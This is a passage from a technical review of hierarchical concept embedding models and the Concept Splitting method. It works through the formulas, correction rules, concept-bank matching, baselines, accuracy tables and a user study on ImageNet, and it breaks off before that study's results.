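As in a CEM, a backbone turns the image into a vector **h**, and two layers per parent concept turn **h** into two shorter vectors of length *m*. These would be the final vectors for "present" and "absent" in a CEM, but in a HiCEM they are preliminary, written here as **u**⁺ and **u**⁻.

Each positive sub-concept *j* has its own layer φ<sub>*j*</sub>, which computes a vector from **u**⁺. A scoring function then turns this vector into the probability that the sub-concept is present:

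$$\mathbf{c}_j^+ = \varphi_j^+(\mathbf{u}^+), \qquad p_j^+ = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_s \cdot \mathbf{c}_j^+ + b_s\big)$$

All sub-concepts share the weights **w**<sub>*s*</sub> and *b*<sub>*s*</sub>. A HiCEM scores one vector at a time because a sub-concept has no "absent" vector, whereas the scoring function of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues takes a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors together.

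The parent's "present" vector is the sum of the sub-concept vectors, each multiplied by its probability:

$$\mathbf{c}^+ = \sum_j p_j^+\,\mathbf{c}_j^+$$

The model builds **c**⁻ in the same way from **u**⁻ and the negative sub-concepts. If a concept has no sub-concepts on one side, the model uses the preliminary vector on that side as the final one and scores it directly.

Next comes the parent's own probability. Let *p*⁺ be the highest probability among the positive sub-concepts and *p*⁻ the highest among the negative ones. If every fruit is one of the listed kinds, fruit is present exactly when at least one of them is, so *p*⁺ is a reasonable estimate for "contains fruit". The negative side gives a second estimate, 1 − *p*⁻. The model averages the two and uses the result to mix the vectors as a CEM does:

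$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^+ + 1 - p^-\big), \qquad \mathbf{c} = p\,\mathbf{c}^+ + (1-p)\,\mathbf{c}^-$$

This example uses invented numbers, *m* = 2 and only two kinds of fruit. There are no negative sub-concepts, so the model scores the "no fruit" vector itself. The same is true in PseudoKitchens, where every withheld concept for "contains fruit" is a kind of fruit.

| Vector | Value | Probability |
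|---|---|---|
| Apples | (2, 1) | 0.9 |
| Pears | (0, 3) | 0.2 |
| No fruit | (1, 0) | 0.3 |

The shared weights are (2.42, 0.63) and the constant is −3.27. For apples, the sum inside σ is 2 × 2.42 + 1 × 0.63 − 3.27 = 2.20, and σ(2.20) ≈ 0.9. The "present" vector is 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 3) = (1.8, 1.5). The probability of fruit is ½(0.9 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.8, so the final fruit vector is 0.8 × (1.8, 1.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (1.64, 1.20).

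### The soft maximum

The model finds the highest sub-concept probability with a smooth approximation:

$$p^+ = \sum_j \text{softmax}(\alpha\,\mathbf{p}^+ - \beta)_j\; p_j^+$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, in the same way as the sparrow scores became probabilities. Hill and colleagues set α to 200 and β to 100, which stretches the probabilities from the range 0 to 1 to the range −100 to 100. But β makes no difference, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor:

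$$\frac{e^{\alpha p_j - \beta}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha p_l - \beta}} = \frac{e^{\alpha p_j}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha p_l}}$$

With α at 200, the largest probability gets nearly all the weight. In the example, the weight of pears is about 10⁻⁶¹. The result differs from the true maximum only when two sub-concepts almost tie, and then only slightly. If apples were at 0.90 and pears at 0.89, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and *p*⁺ would be 0.899.

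Taking the maximum also affects training, because an error in the parent's probability changes almost only the sub-concept with the highest score. Suppose a scene contains pears but no apples, and the model gives apples 0.4 and pears 0.3. The label "contains fruit" then raises the probability of apples instead of pears. Only the sub-concept labels can correct this error.

### Training on parents and sub-concepts

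Like joint training of a CBM, training a HiCEM minimises a weighted sum of task and concept penalties. Hill and colleagues set the concept weight λ to 10 and make random corrections during training, as in a CEM. Both penalties are cross-entropies. For a concept with probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* if the concept is present and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is absent.

The published formula includes only the parents' probabilities in the concept penalty. The penalty must also use the sub-concept labels, since the scores are supposed to match them. Hill and colleagues also train a control model with the same architecture but no sub-concept labels, which would be identical to the HiCEM if the HiCEM's penalty ignored those labels.

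People supply the parent labels, but the new sub-concept labels depend on the first CEM's predictions, so the two can conflict. If that CEM mistook an onion for an apple in a scene without fruit, the scene may be labelled as containing apples but not fruit. The HiCEM can't match both labels, because a probability of 1 for apples makes the probability of fruit at least ½.

### What the label predictor receives

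The HiCEM joins the final vectors of all parent concepts end to end and passes them to a linear label predictor. It doesn't pass on the sub-concept vectors separately. PseudoKitchens has 20 parent concepts: the three groups "fruit", "vegetables" and "pasta", and 17 ungrouped ingredients such as garlic. With *m* = 16, the label predictor receives 320 numbers, however many sub-concepts there are. A CEM that also listed the 12 grouped ingredients would pass on 512. On MNIST-ADD, the HiCEM passes on 32 numbers, compared with 256 for the CEM.

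Because the label predictor is linear, a person can still work out how much each sub-concept contributed. If **v** holds a recipe's weights for the fruit vector, the contribution of fruit to that recipe's score is

$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{c} = \sum_j p\,p_j^+\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{c}_j^+) + (1-p)\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{c}^-)$$

Suppose the weights for fruit salad are (1, 1). Apples then contribute 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.16, pears 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.48, and the "no fruit" vector 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. These add up to 2.84, the sum of the two entries of the final fruit vector. An ordinary CEM trained only on "contains fruit" gives no such breakdown.

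The breakdown has limits as an explanation. All the fruits share the same weights **v**, so apples can count for a recipe and pears against it only if their vectors point in suitably different directions. The vectors also depend on **h**, as they do in a CEM, so leakage can occur in the sub-concepts as well.

### How far a parent and its sub-concepts can disagree

In the example, the probability of apples is 0.9 and that of fruit is 0.8, the same kind of contradiction as in a flat model. The formula for *p* gives a parent a lower probability than its most likely positive sub-concept whenever *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ exceeds 1.

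The formula does limit the disagreement. Since *p*⁻ lies between 0 and 1, it follows that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p^+ \;\le\; p \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + p^+)$$

With apples at 0.80, fruit can't fall below 0.40, whereas the flat model put it at 0.31. But 0.40 is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the model can still predict apples without fruit. This happens when the probability of apples is above 0.5 and *p*⁻ is even higher. For example, if apples is at 0.6, pears is lower and *p*⁻ is 0.7, the probability of fruit is 0.45.

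Other hierarchical classifiers rule this out completely. The method in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) gives every class its own output, then raises a parent's output to match its child's whenever the child's is higher. If apples scored 0.9 and fruit 0.8, it would raise fruit to 0.9, so no cut-off could yield apples without fruit. *GHiML* (2026), which applies the method to images of the seabed, calls it the predominant framework for this kind of constraint.

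A HiCEM relies on training to make its two estimates agree. If the labels are consistent and the model learns them well, *p*⁺ is near 1 and *p*⁻ near 0 when fruit is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The estimates are most likely to conflict on unusual images, where the model's scores are less reliable.

The architecture also guarantees that a sub-concept affects the answer only through its parent's vector. Its weight in that vector is *p* × *p*<sub>*j*</sub>, so a low parent probability reduces the influence of every positive sub-concept. This doesn't ensure that the sub-concept is a kind of its parent, and neither do the labels from Concept Splitting.

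### Correcting fruit, apples or pears

A person can correct a HiCEM at both levels. For a parent, the rule is the same as in a CEM. For a positive sub-concept, the rule depends on the correction:

- If the sub-concept is absent, the model sets its probability to 0.
- If it is present, the model sets its probability to 1 and those of all other positive sub-concepts of the same parent to 0. It also sets the parent to present, so the parent's vector becomes the vector of that one sub-concept.

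Negative sub-concepts work the same way, except that marking one as present sets the parent to absent. On MNIST-ADD, for example, correcting the first digit to 3 also sets "first digit greater than 3" to absent.

The table shows each possible correction applied to the original prediction from the example, assuming the model recomputes the parent's probability after a sub-concept is set to 0.

| Correction | Apples | Pears | Fruit | Fruit vector |
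|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (1.64, 1.20) |
| Apples absent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | (0.55, 0.27) |
| Pears present | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 3) |
| Fruit present | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | (1.8, 1.5) |
| Fruit absent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | (1, 0) |

Correcting "pears" upwards also corrects "fruit", whereas a flat model would need a separate correction for "fruit". Correcting "fruit" to absent leaves "apples" at 0.9 in the list of predictions, but "apples" no longer affects the answer because the label predictor receives only the "no fruit" vector.

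Removing the apples lowers the probability of fruit from 0.8 to 0.45, so the model predicts that there is no fruit. This makes sense if apples and pears are the only kinds of fruit. But a person who rejects "apples" may be looking at an orange, and the correction would then change a correct prediction of fruit to an incorrect one.

### Two kinds of fruit in one scene

The rule for "present" assumes that only one positive sub-concept of a parent can be present at a time. This is true of the digits in MNIST-ADD and of pasta in PseudoKitchens, where a recipe never contains more than one type. The assumption also suits the clustering variant of Concept Splitting. It does not suit sparse autoencoder features, which can be active together, or a fruit salad with several fruits.

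Suppose the scene in the example contains both apples and pears, but the model has detected the apples and missed the pears. When a person marks the pears as present, the probability of apples drops from 0.9 to 0, which makes a correct prediction wrong. Marking the apples as present then removes the pears, so no sequence of corrections under these rules ends with both fruits present.

This may not matter for a fruit salad, since any fruit will do, but it could matter more for vegetables. Risotto always contains onions, and a particular risotto may also contain potatoes. If a person marks the potatoes as present, the vegetable vector becomes the one for potatoes alone. Chips contain potatoes and no onions, so an accurate correction has removed information that would have distinguished the two recipes. The label predictor can still use other ingredients, such as rice.

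Hill and colleagues report that correcting sub-concepts raises overall accuracy on the kitchens, and raises it more than in a CEM that has the same concepts in a flat list. The rule therefore does not cancel the benefit of corrections on average. The published results don't separate scenes with one kind of fruit or vegetable from scenes with several, so it is unknown how much the assumption hurts performance.

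A gentler rule would set pears to 1, switch on the parent and leave apples at 0.9. The fruit vector would then be 0.9 × (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (1.8, 3.9), which includes both fruits. The sum that defines **c**⁺ already allows this, so only the correction rule would need to change. The existing rule is better for digits, because a digit can't be both a 5 and a 6.

### A fruit that is not on the list

Using *p*⁺ as an estimate for the parent assumes that the positive sub-concepts cover every case of it, which Concept Splitting does not ensure. Before training the HiCEM in their experiments, Hill and colleagues also drop every discovered sub-concept they can't match to a withheld concept. On ImageNet, they keep only those they selected for a user study, so a broad parent such as "vehicle" may well lack sub-concepts for some kinds of vehicle.

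Suppose no discovered sub-concept matches pineapples, and the only fruit in a smoothie scene is a pineapple. The correct labels are "yes" for fruit and "no" for every listed fruit. If the model gets the listed fruits right, *p*⁺ is 0 and the probability of fruit can't exceed 0.5, even with *p*⁻ at 0. To exceed 0.5, the model has to score a listed fruit above 0 even though it isn't in the scene.

The penalties show which error training favours. Let *q* be the false score of one listed fruit, with the other fruits and *p*⁻ at 0. If both labels count equally, the combined penalty is

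$$-\ln\frac{1+q}{2} - \ln(1-q) = -\ln\frac{1-q^2}{2}$$

This is lowest at *q* = 0, so the best solution for this scene leaves fruit at 0.5. If the parent label counted three times as much, the best solution would be *q* = 0.5, with fruit at 0.75 and a false score for, say, apples. Hill and colleagues weight the concept penalties on PseudoKitchens to compensate for imbalanced labels, so either outcome seems possible.

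ROC-AUC could stay high despite this problem, because a probability of 0.5 for the pineapple scene still ranks above scenes without fruit if those get values near 0. The HiCEM could therefore be underconfident on uncovered fruits even though its average ROC-AUC for the labelled concepts on PseudoKitchens is 0.91, against 0.92 for the CEM. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off, measured only on scenes with uncovered fruits, would be more informative.

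The 2020 coherent classifier avoids this difficulty because the parent has its own output. Its training penalty also leaves out a child's score when the child is actually absent, so a false score for apples can't help satisfy the label "contains fruit". In *Digging Deeper*, Hill and colleagues likewise stop deriving the parent's probability from its sub-concepts.

### Correcting a parent when every sub-concept is near zero

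The weighted sum causes a related problem when someone corrects the parent concept. If the model gives every fruit a probability near 0, **c**⁺ is also close to zero unless the sub-concept vectors are very long. With five fruits at 0.01 each and vectors no longer than 3, the length of **c**⁺ is at most 5 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.15. Correcting "contains fruit" to present replaces the fruit vector with this short one. In a CEM, the same correction uses a "present" vector that a separate layer computes without scaling it by a probability.

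This follows from the formulas, but it seems to conflict with the experiments. Hill and colleagues find that correcting the labelled concepts works as well in HiCEMs as in CEMs on all their datasets. Several explanations could reconcile the two.

The simplest explanation is that the case is rare. When the model misses fruit, it may still give one of the fruits a probability of 0.3 or 0.4, which leaves a usable vector. In PseudoKitchens, 17 of the 20 labelled concepts are also unaffected because they have no sub-concepts, so their "present" vectors come straight from a layer, as in a CEM. Unaffected concepts can't explain the result on MNIST-ADD, where both labelled concepts have sub-concepts.

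A vector near zero can also be useful. Before the correction, the label predictor received mostly the "no fruit" vector, which may be strong evidence against a smoothie. The correction removes that evidence, even if it adds little evidence of fruit. The model can learn to use the near-zero vector through random corrections during training, which sometimes set a parent to present while its sub-concepts still have low scores. These corrections may also lead the model to raise those scores or lengthen the sub-concept vectors.

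The reported averages show that the problem does little harm overall, but they don't show how well corrections work on the images where it occurs. One could test this directly by selecting images on which the HiCEM misses a parent concept and gives each of that parent's positive sub-concepts a probability below 0.05, then comparing the effect of the same correction in both models.

A catch-all sub-concept, "other fruit", might help with both this problem and the missing pineapple. Its label would be "yes" whenever people have marked fruit as present but none of the discovered fruits is present. This label could be computed from the training set without further annotation.

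## Tests of discovered sub-concepts against withheld labels

Checking whether Concept Splitting finds real sub-concepts requires the fine labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary. Hill and colleagues therefore take datasets that already have fine labels, merge those labels into coarse ones, and train the first CEM on the coarse labels. They put the fine labels in a concept bank, which they use afterwards to identify and score the discovered sub-concepts. The bank also determines which sub-concepts the HiCEM learns, which makes the results harder to interpret.

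### Coarse labels made from fine ones

Five datasets have a concept bank:

| Dataset | Coarse training labels | Fine labels in the concept bank |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | Whether each digit is greater than 3 | 14: the exact value of each digit |
| SHAPES | Polygon or not; light or dark shape; light or dark background | 12: four shapes, four shape colours, four background colours |
| CUB (birds) | "Light" and "dark" for each of 16 body parts | The exact colour of each part |
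| AwA2 (animals) | "Patterned", "distal limb", "teeth" and "weapons", plus 70 unmerged attributes | 15, such as stripes, hooves and tusks |
| PseudoKitchens | Fruit, vegetables and pasta, plus 17 single ingredients | 12: five fruits, five vegetables, two kinds of pasta |

Labels made this way are tidier than most real ones. The five fruits in the bank are the only fruits in the dataset, so whenever "contains fruit" is true, at least one of them is present. The HiCEM's formula for the parent probability relies on this condition, which may not hold in a new application.

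Results on AwA2 provide little evidence about saving labels. The dataset has 85 attributes, and Hill and colleagues merged only 15, so the first CEM still trained on the other 70. *Train it, Extend it, Retrain it* also confirms that every image of an animal class has the same attributes. A model trained on the class and 70 of its attributes has many ways to work out whether the animal has tusks.

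Hill and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and averaged the results on held-out test images. On ImageNet, which has no fine labels, they trained once and relied on a user study to judge the sub-concepts.

### The rendered kitchens

Hill and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to build the PseudoKitchens dataset for these experiments. It has 10,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 1,000 test images, and its 10 recipes use 29 ingredients.

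For each image, a script picks a random recipe and one of five kitchens, then varies the floor, walls, lighting and camera position. It places the ingredients on free surfaces without overlap, rotates and scales them, and adds irrelevant objects such as saucepans. Most ingredients have several 3D models, so a network can't learn to recognise them by memorising a single model of each. Rendering takes about 10 seconds per image, or roughly 33 hours for the whole dataset on one graphics card.

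The camera sometimes misses an ingredient, or another object hides it. This may be one reason even an ordinary network identifies only 67% of the recipes.

Because a script places every object, the labels contain no annotation errors. The dataset also includes masks that mark the exact pixels each ingredient covers. Researchers could use these masks to check whether an "onion" feature responds to the onion or to the worktop around it, but the published scores use only whether each ingredient is present or absent.

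### Matching features to the concept bank

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces 12,288 unnamed features for each set of embeddings. Hill and colleagues specify in advance which parent each bank concept belongs to, such as "contains apples" under "contains fruit". For each bank concept, they compute the ROC-AUC of every feature found under that parent and match the concept to the feature with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.7.

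They exclude every unmatched feature from both the evaluation and the HiCEM's training labels. In PseudoKitchens, the "present" sets of fruit, vegetables and pasta yield 36,864 features in total, and at most 12 of these become sub-concepts in the model.

A feature's labels are only "yes" or "no", so its ROC-AUC reduces to a simple average:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of positives labelled yes} + \text{share of negatives labelled no})$$

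Suppose 300 of 1,000 scenes contain onions, and a feature labels 130 of those 300 "yes" and every other scene "no". Its score is ½(0.43 + 1) = 0.72, which is enough for a match. The HiCEM would then learn "contains onions" from labels that are wrong for 170 of the 300 onion scenes.

The rule also affects the averages, because a bank concept without a match does not lower the score. A method that finds three digits perfectly would therefore beat one that finds all seven fairly well. The published score tables don't include the number of matched bank concepts, which would show how much of the hierarchy the method recovers.

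### Scores with and without discovered labels

After training the HiCEM on the matched labels, Hill and colleagues compared its sub-concept predictions with the true fine labels of the test images. As a control, they scored a HiCEM trained without sub-concept labels, matching its sub-concepts to the bank by its predictions on the training images. The table gives the average ROC-AUC:

| Model | MNIST-ADD | SHAPES | CUB | AwA2 | PseudoKitchens |
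|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCEM with discovered labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Flat CEM with discovered labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| HiCEM without sub-concept labels | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Label-free CBM | – | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | – |

The discovered labels raised the score on every dataset, by 0.04 on the birds and by 0.15 on the animals. Most scores varied by 0.02 or less between seeds, but the control's score on PseudoKitchens varied by 0.06.

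A flat CEM that learned the discovered sub-concepts alongside their parents predicted the sub-concepts as well as HiCEM did, so the improvement comes from the discovered labels and not from the HiCEM architecture.

The comparison with label-free models is less exact. For the bird dataset, Hill and colleagues took 27 concepts that a language model had proposed for an existing label-free model and matched them by hand to the dataset's attributes. Some of these concepts, such as a large bill and a streaked back, aren't colours, so the scores of 0.77 and 0.85 cover partly different concepts.

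The control rules out the possibility that the HiCEM architecture and the task labels are enough to produce these sub-concepts without splitting. But the control has only as many sub-concepts as the HiCEM it copies, whereas Concept Splitting has thousands of candidates to match with the bank, so some of the difference could come from having more candidates.

### What the parent concept gives away

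The 0.5 ROC-AUC of random guessing is too low a baseline for judging a sub-concept's score of 0.88. A model that detects fruit but cannot distinguish kinds of fruit would already score above 0.5 on apples, because it can rule them out in every scene without fruit.

The recipes can be used to estimate how much this is worth. Suppose fruit salads and smoothies are equally likely to contain one, two, three, four or five kinds of fruit. Out of 1,000 scenes, 120 would contain apples, 180 would contain only other fruit and 700 would contain no fruit. Labelling all 300 fruit scenes "apples" finds every scene with apples and correctly rejects 700 of the 880 without them (80%), so the ROC-AUC is ½(1 + 0.80) = 0.90.

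The same calculation gives a parent-only baseline for three of the datasets. For SHAPES, it assumes that two of the four colours count as light and two as dark.

| Dataset | True parent label only | HiCEM without sub-concept labels | HiCEM with discovered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SHAPES | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

These baselines, which are not published results, show that 0.7 is a low threshold for a match. A feature that is active on every image with a first digit above 3 would score 0.83 for "the first digit is 6", although it only repeats the parent concept.

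On MNIST-ADD and SHAPES, the HiCEM clearly recovers more detail than its parent concepts alone would allow, though less than the score of 0.93 suggests. If every bank concept was matched, the scores imply a ROC-AUC of about 0.85 for telling a digit from others on the same side of 3, and 0.82 for the corresponding distinctions on SHAPES. The control reaches about 0.69 on both.

The kitchen results are harder to judge because the model also makes mistakes in detecting the parent concepts. Its average ROC-AUC for the 20 labelled concepts is 0.91. If it detected fruit, vegetables and pasta that well but could not tell their sub-concepts apart, it would score about 0.83 on those sub-concepts. The measured 0.88 would then imply a ROC-AUC of about 0.76 for telling apple scenes from other fruit scenes. But these three parents may be easier to detect than garlic or spice. If their ROC-AUC were 0.98,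 detecting the parents alone would be enough to produce the 0.88.

On PseudoKitchens, the control scores 0.75, below the 0.83 that a model could plausibly get by using its score for "fruit" as the score for each kind of fruit. The 0.13 improvement over the control therefore probably overstates what splitting adds. This matters because the fine concepts are harder to infer from the task label in this dataset than in the others.

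A direct test would measure "contains apples" only on scenes that contain fruit. Hill and colleagues already have the labels for this test, and its result would not depend on how many scenes have no fruit.

### Choosing a feature when the answer is known

Another weakness of the matching rule is that it uses the fine labels to select what the HiCEM will learn. Each SAE feature is a linear classifier, so using known labels to choose the best of 12,288 features resembles training a linear probe, except that the search covers a fixed list instead of adjusting the weights. A probe trained to detect "contains apples" would show that the embedding encodes apples, but it would not count as discovering the concept without labels.

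Luck alone can't explain the matches. With 10,000 training images, even the best of 24,576 random labels would reach a ROC-AUC of only about 0.53 for a single digit. But the features all depend on an embedding that contains a lot of information, and they all separate one parent value from the other, so some may match a bank concept well even if the SAE has learned nothing about that concept in particular. A linear probe trained on the same embeddings would show the best result one could expect.

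Concept Splitting could save most of the labelling work even if it needs some fine labels. Selecting one of 12,288 features takes less than 14 bits of information, far less than 10,000 individual labels provide. A person who wants an apple feature could probably choose one using about 100 labelled scenes, half of them with apples. In a sample that small, the best of 12,288 useless features would score about 0.70 by luck, but a feature with a true score of 0.9 would usually stand out.

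That person has to know to look for apples. The abstract of *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* says the method discovers sub-concepts "without requiring additional annotations", but a concept bank can test only for sub-concepts that somebody expected. Without a bank, a person has to choose from the features by eye, and the scores don't measure how often they would choose well.

The 2024 version of the method offers some evidence on this because it started from the discovered concepts rather than the bank. It produced ten concepts per dataset, and Hill and colleagues matched all ten on digits, simple shapes and birds, and nine on animals. The selection was less wasteful, but the method still had to reject an average of 217 duplicates on birds. A match also didn't guarantee a clean concept, since the second digit was a 3 in about 10% of the images labelled "the second digit is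 1".

### Clustering and ideal embeddings

The clustering variant of Concept Splitting, which divides the embeddings into groups that don't overlap, relies less on selection. Hill and colleagues give each cluster the name of the bank concept it fits best, without a minimum score, and merge clusters that get the same name. No cluster drops out for being meaningless. The variant's average sub-concept ROC-AUC was close to that of the SAE on most datasets:

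| Method | MNIST-ADD | SHAPES | CUB | PseudoKitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SAE | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

These results make it less likely that the SAE's scores come mainly from having thousands of features to choose from. The evidence is not quite independent of the bank, because the merging step uses the bank's labels. A bank concept that fits no cluster still doesn't count against the method. Clustering also uses a second backbone, DINOv2, which may explain part of its lead on the birds. Another likely reason is that bird photographs group naturally by species, and species determines the colours in the training labels. The parent-only baseline applies to clusters too.

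Task accuracy was similar for both methods. The HiCEM trained on clusters was 2 percentage points more accurate on the birds and 2 points less accurate on the kitchens.

On MNIST-ADD, the HiCEM trained on labels derived from the artificial embeddings reached a sub-concept ROC-AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the real embeddings. The HiCEM can therefore detect digits almost perfectly when its labels are right, so the errors in the normal experiment must arise earlier, when the CEM forms its embeddings or the SAE splits them.

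Better sub-concepts barely helped with the task itself. Accuracy on the sums rose only from 92% to 93%.

### The effect on task accuracy

Explaining a prediction in more detail would be less attractive if it made the model worse at its task. On most datasets, it hardly did:

| Model | MNIST-ADD | SHAPES | CUB | AwA2 | PseudoKitchens | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94% | 89% | 80% | 98% | 67% | 77% |
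| CEM, coarse labels only | 92% | 89% | 76% | 98% | 66% | 79% |
| CEM with discovered labels | 93% | 87% | 79% | 98% | 66% | – |
| HiCEM with discovered labels | 92% | 87% | 74% | 98% | 65% | 78% |
| HiCEM without sub-concept labels | 93% | 88% | 77% | 98% | 64% | – |

The HiCEM is never more than 2 points below the CEM it replaces, as Hill and colleagues point out. On the birds, though, the more relevant comparison is with the flat CEM that learned the same discovered sub-concepts. The flat model got 79% of the species right and the HiCEM got 74%, and each result varied by about 1 point between seeds.

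The flat CEM's wider bottleneck can explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because the control has the same narrow bottleneck as the HiCEM and reached 77%. Having to match the discovered labels seems to lower the HiCEM's score by about 3 points, perhaps because each parent vector now has to be a mixture of colour vectors, which leaves it less freedom to encode the species in other ways.

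The HiCEM also detected the coarse bird concepts slightly less well than the CEM, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.95. On the other datasets, the two models' scores were within 0.01 of each other.

The ImageNet results come from a single training run, so differences of 1 or 2 points mean little. Hill and colleagues also trained the HiCEM for at most 25 passes through the data and the other models for up to 50. The experiment still shows that the architecture works with 1,000 classes and over a million images, but not that the discovered sub-concepts are correct.

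### Correcting the discovered sub-concepts

The HiCEM responds better to corrections of discovered concepts than the 2024 version. Hill and colleagues had a simulated expert correct the HiCEM's sub-concepts using the labels in the concept bank, and accuracy generally rose as the expert corrected more of them. Some corrections had no effect, and a few lowered accuracy very slightly.

Correcting the control's sub-concepts could also lower accuracy, as one would expect if they don't represent the concepts that the matching rule assigned to them. The comparison is good evidence that the discovered labels give the sub-concepts a usable meaning.

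An expert's correction can do harm even when it is right, because the discovered feature differs from the bank concept. For example, a HiCEM might learn "apples" from a feature that is active mainly on apples in smoothies. When the expert marks apples as present in a fruit salad, the model then inserts a vector that is also associated with smoothies. Mislabelled training images could cause similar problems.

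On the bird and kitchen datasets, corrections improved the HiCEM more than they improved the flat CEM with the same discovered sub-concepts. This result is the main experimental argument for the hierarchy, since the two models detect the sub-concepts equally well. On the other datasets, the HiCEM did not have this advantage.

The HiCEM starts 5 points below the flat model on the bird data, which weakens the argument because a larger improvement may not make it the more accurate model in the end. The comparison is fairer on the kitchen data, where the two models start within a point of each other.

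Each correction also changes more concepts in the HiCEM than in the flat model. For example, marking "apples" as present in the HiCEM also changes "fruit" and the other fruits. An interface for the flat model could apply the same rule automatically. Without a comparison against a flat model corrected this way, it is unclear whether the advantage comes from the HiCEM's architecture or from its correction rule.

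Corrections to bird colours are also unusually informative, because the colour labels come from a majority vote within each species. An expert who relies on these labels supplies the typical colours of the correct species, even when the photograph shows something else. After enough corrections, the model has a description that fits few other species. Kitchen scenes with the same recipe have different ingredients, so corrections there don't identify the recipe in this way.

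Correcting the coarse concepts works as well in HiCEMs as in CEMs, so adding sub-concepts doesn't appear to make the original concepts less useful to an expert.

### Attempts to repeat the results

The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The follow-up, *Digging Deeper*, is by the same three researchers and uses the same matching rule. It copies the earlier HiCEM scores for MNIST-ADD, SHAPES, CUB and AwA2 without rerunning the experiments, so its tables don't confirm those scores.

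It does contain one new measurement, on a version of the kitchens with 12 recipes and several varieties of apple, potato and pepper. The HiCEM's average ROC-AUC for discovered sub-concepts was 0.80 on this version, compared with 0.88 on the original kitchens. Both new recipes contain apples, so a smaller share of scenes has no fruit, and the parent concept is less useful for predicting its sub-concepts. By the same estimate as before, the parent-only baseline falls from 0.90 to 0.87, which accounts for only part of the HiCEM's decline. The new task is also harder in general, since the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

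An outside group could repeat the original experiments with modest computing resources. Hill and colleagues have released their code and estimate that all their work, including preliminary experiments, took about 300 hours on a single graphics card. Using the stored embeddings, the group could also test sub-concepts only where their parent is present, count the matches, and try random directions in place of the SAE's features, with little extra computing time.

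## Whether people recognise the discovered sub-concepts

ImageNet has no withheld fine labels, so Hill and colleagues asked people to judge the sub-concepts discovered in it. Twenty participants decided whether the sub-concepts' names made sense and matched the labelled images. An automatic method chose the names, so the study tested that method as well as Concept Splitting.

### From a group of images to a word

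Hill and colleagues took the coarse labels from the WordNet database. They chose 55 broad categories, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", and labelled each image with every one of these categories that is above the image's class in WordNet's hierarchy.

Rao and colleagues could name their features by finding the closest word, because their autoencoder worked in CLIP's space. This method doesn't work for Concept Splitting's features, because they are in the CEM's embedding space, which has no words.

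Hill and colleagues therefore name a feature through its images. For each sub-concept, they train a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors to separate the images labelled "yes" from the rest. The probe has weights **w** and a constant *b*. They then give it CLIP's text vector **t**(*v*) for each word *v* in a list of 20,000 common English words, and the highest-scoring word becomes the name:

$$\text{name} = \arg\max_{v}\; \big(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{t}(v) + b\big)$$

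CLIP embeds images and words in the same space, so a probe that has learned to pick out images of ships should also give the word "ships" a high score, even though it was trained only on images.

### Good groups with bad names

The method always returns a word, even if none of the 20,000 fits. It can also return a word for something that merely accompanies the sub-concept. These invented examples show how a name and its group of images can differ in quality, with "vehicle" as the parent concept:

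| Images in the group | Name | Is it an example of a vehicle? | Do the images show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ambulances | "hospital" | No | Mostly no |
| Yellow vehicles of all kinds | "yellow" | No | Yes |
| Ships mixed with other vehicles | "ships" | Yes | Sometimes |
| A random selection of vehicles | "vehicles" | They are the same | Yes |

The ambulances are a good sub-concept but get the worst answers. The random selection adds nothing to the parent concept, yet its name fits every image.

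Names that are too broad seem especially likely because the probe compares each group with all other images, including those without the parent concept. Much of what distinguishes sports cars from the rest of ImageNet is that they are vehicles. A probe trained only on images of vehicles would have to find what distinguishes sports cars from other vehicles, so the resulting name might be more specific.

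Hill and colleagues asked only whether an image showed the named thing, so a "no" could mean that the name was wrong or that the image didn't belong in the group. Rao and colleagues separated these two errors in their own user study by first asking whether the images that activated a feature most strongly had a consistent meaning, and then whether the name was accurate.

Naming errors are a known problem with this kind of method. Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues repeated the main experiments of Rao and colleagues in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They confirmed the core ideas, but to a lesser extent than the original paper. Many features did not seem to match their assigned names. An improved matching method made the concepts significantly more interpretable in a user study, but slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

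### Twenty people and 1,700 answers

The participants were mostly students and colleagues from the researchers' own and other universities, along with friends and family. Hill and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth and did not pay them. Each person answered up to 100 questions on a website, with a warning that some of the words came from an automatic process and might not make sense.

One type of question asked whether the sub-concept was an example of its parent concept. For comparison, some of these questions used a random word from the naming vocabulary instead of the sub-concept's name. The other type showed an image and asked whether it showed the sub-concept. Here the comparison used random ImageNet images. Hill and colleagues discarded each person's first five answers of each type to allow for learning, which left 1,700 answers:

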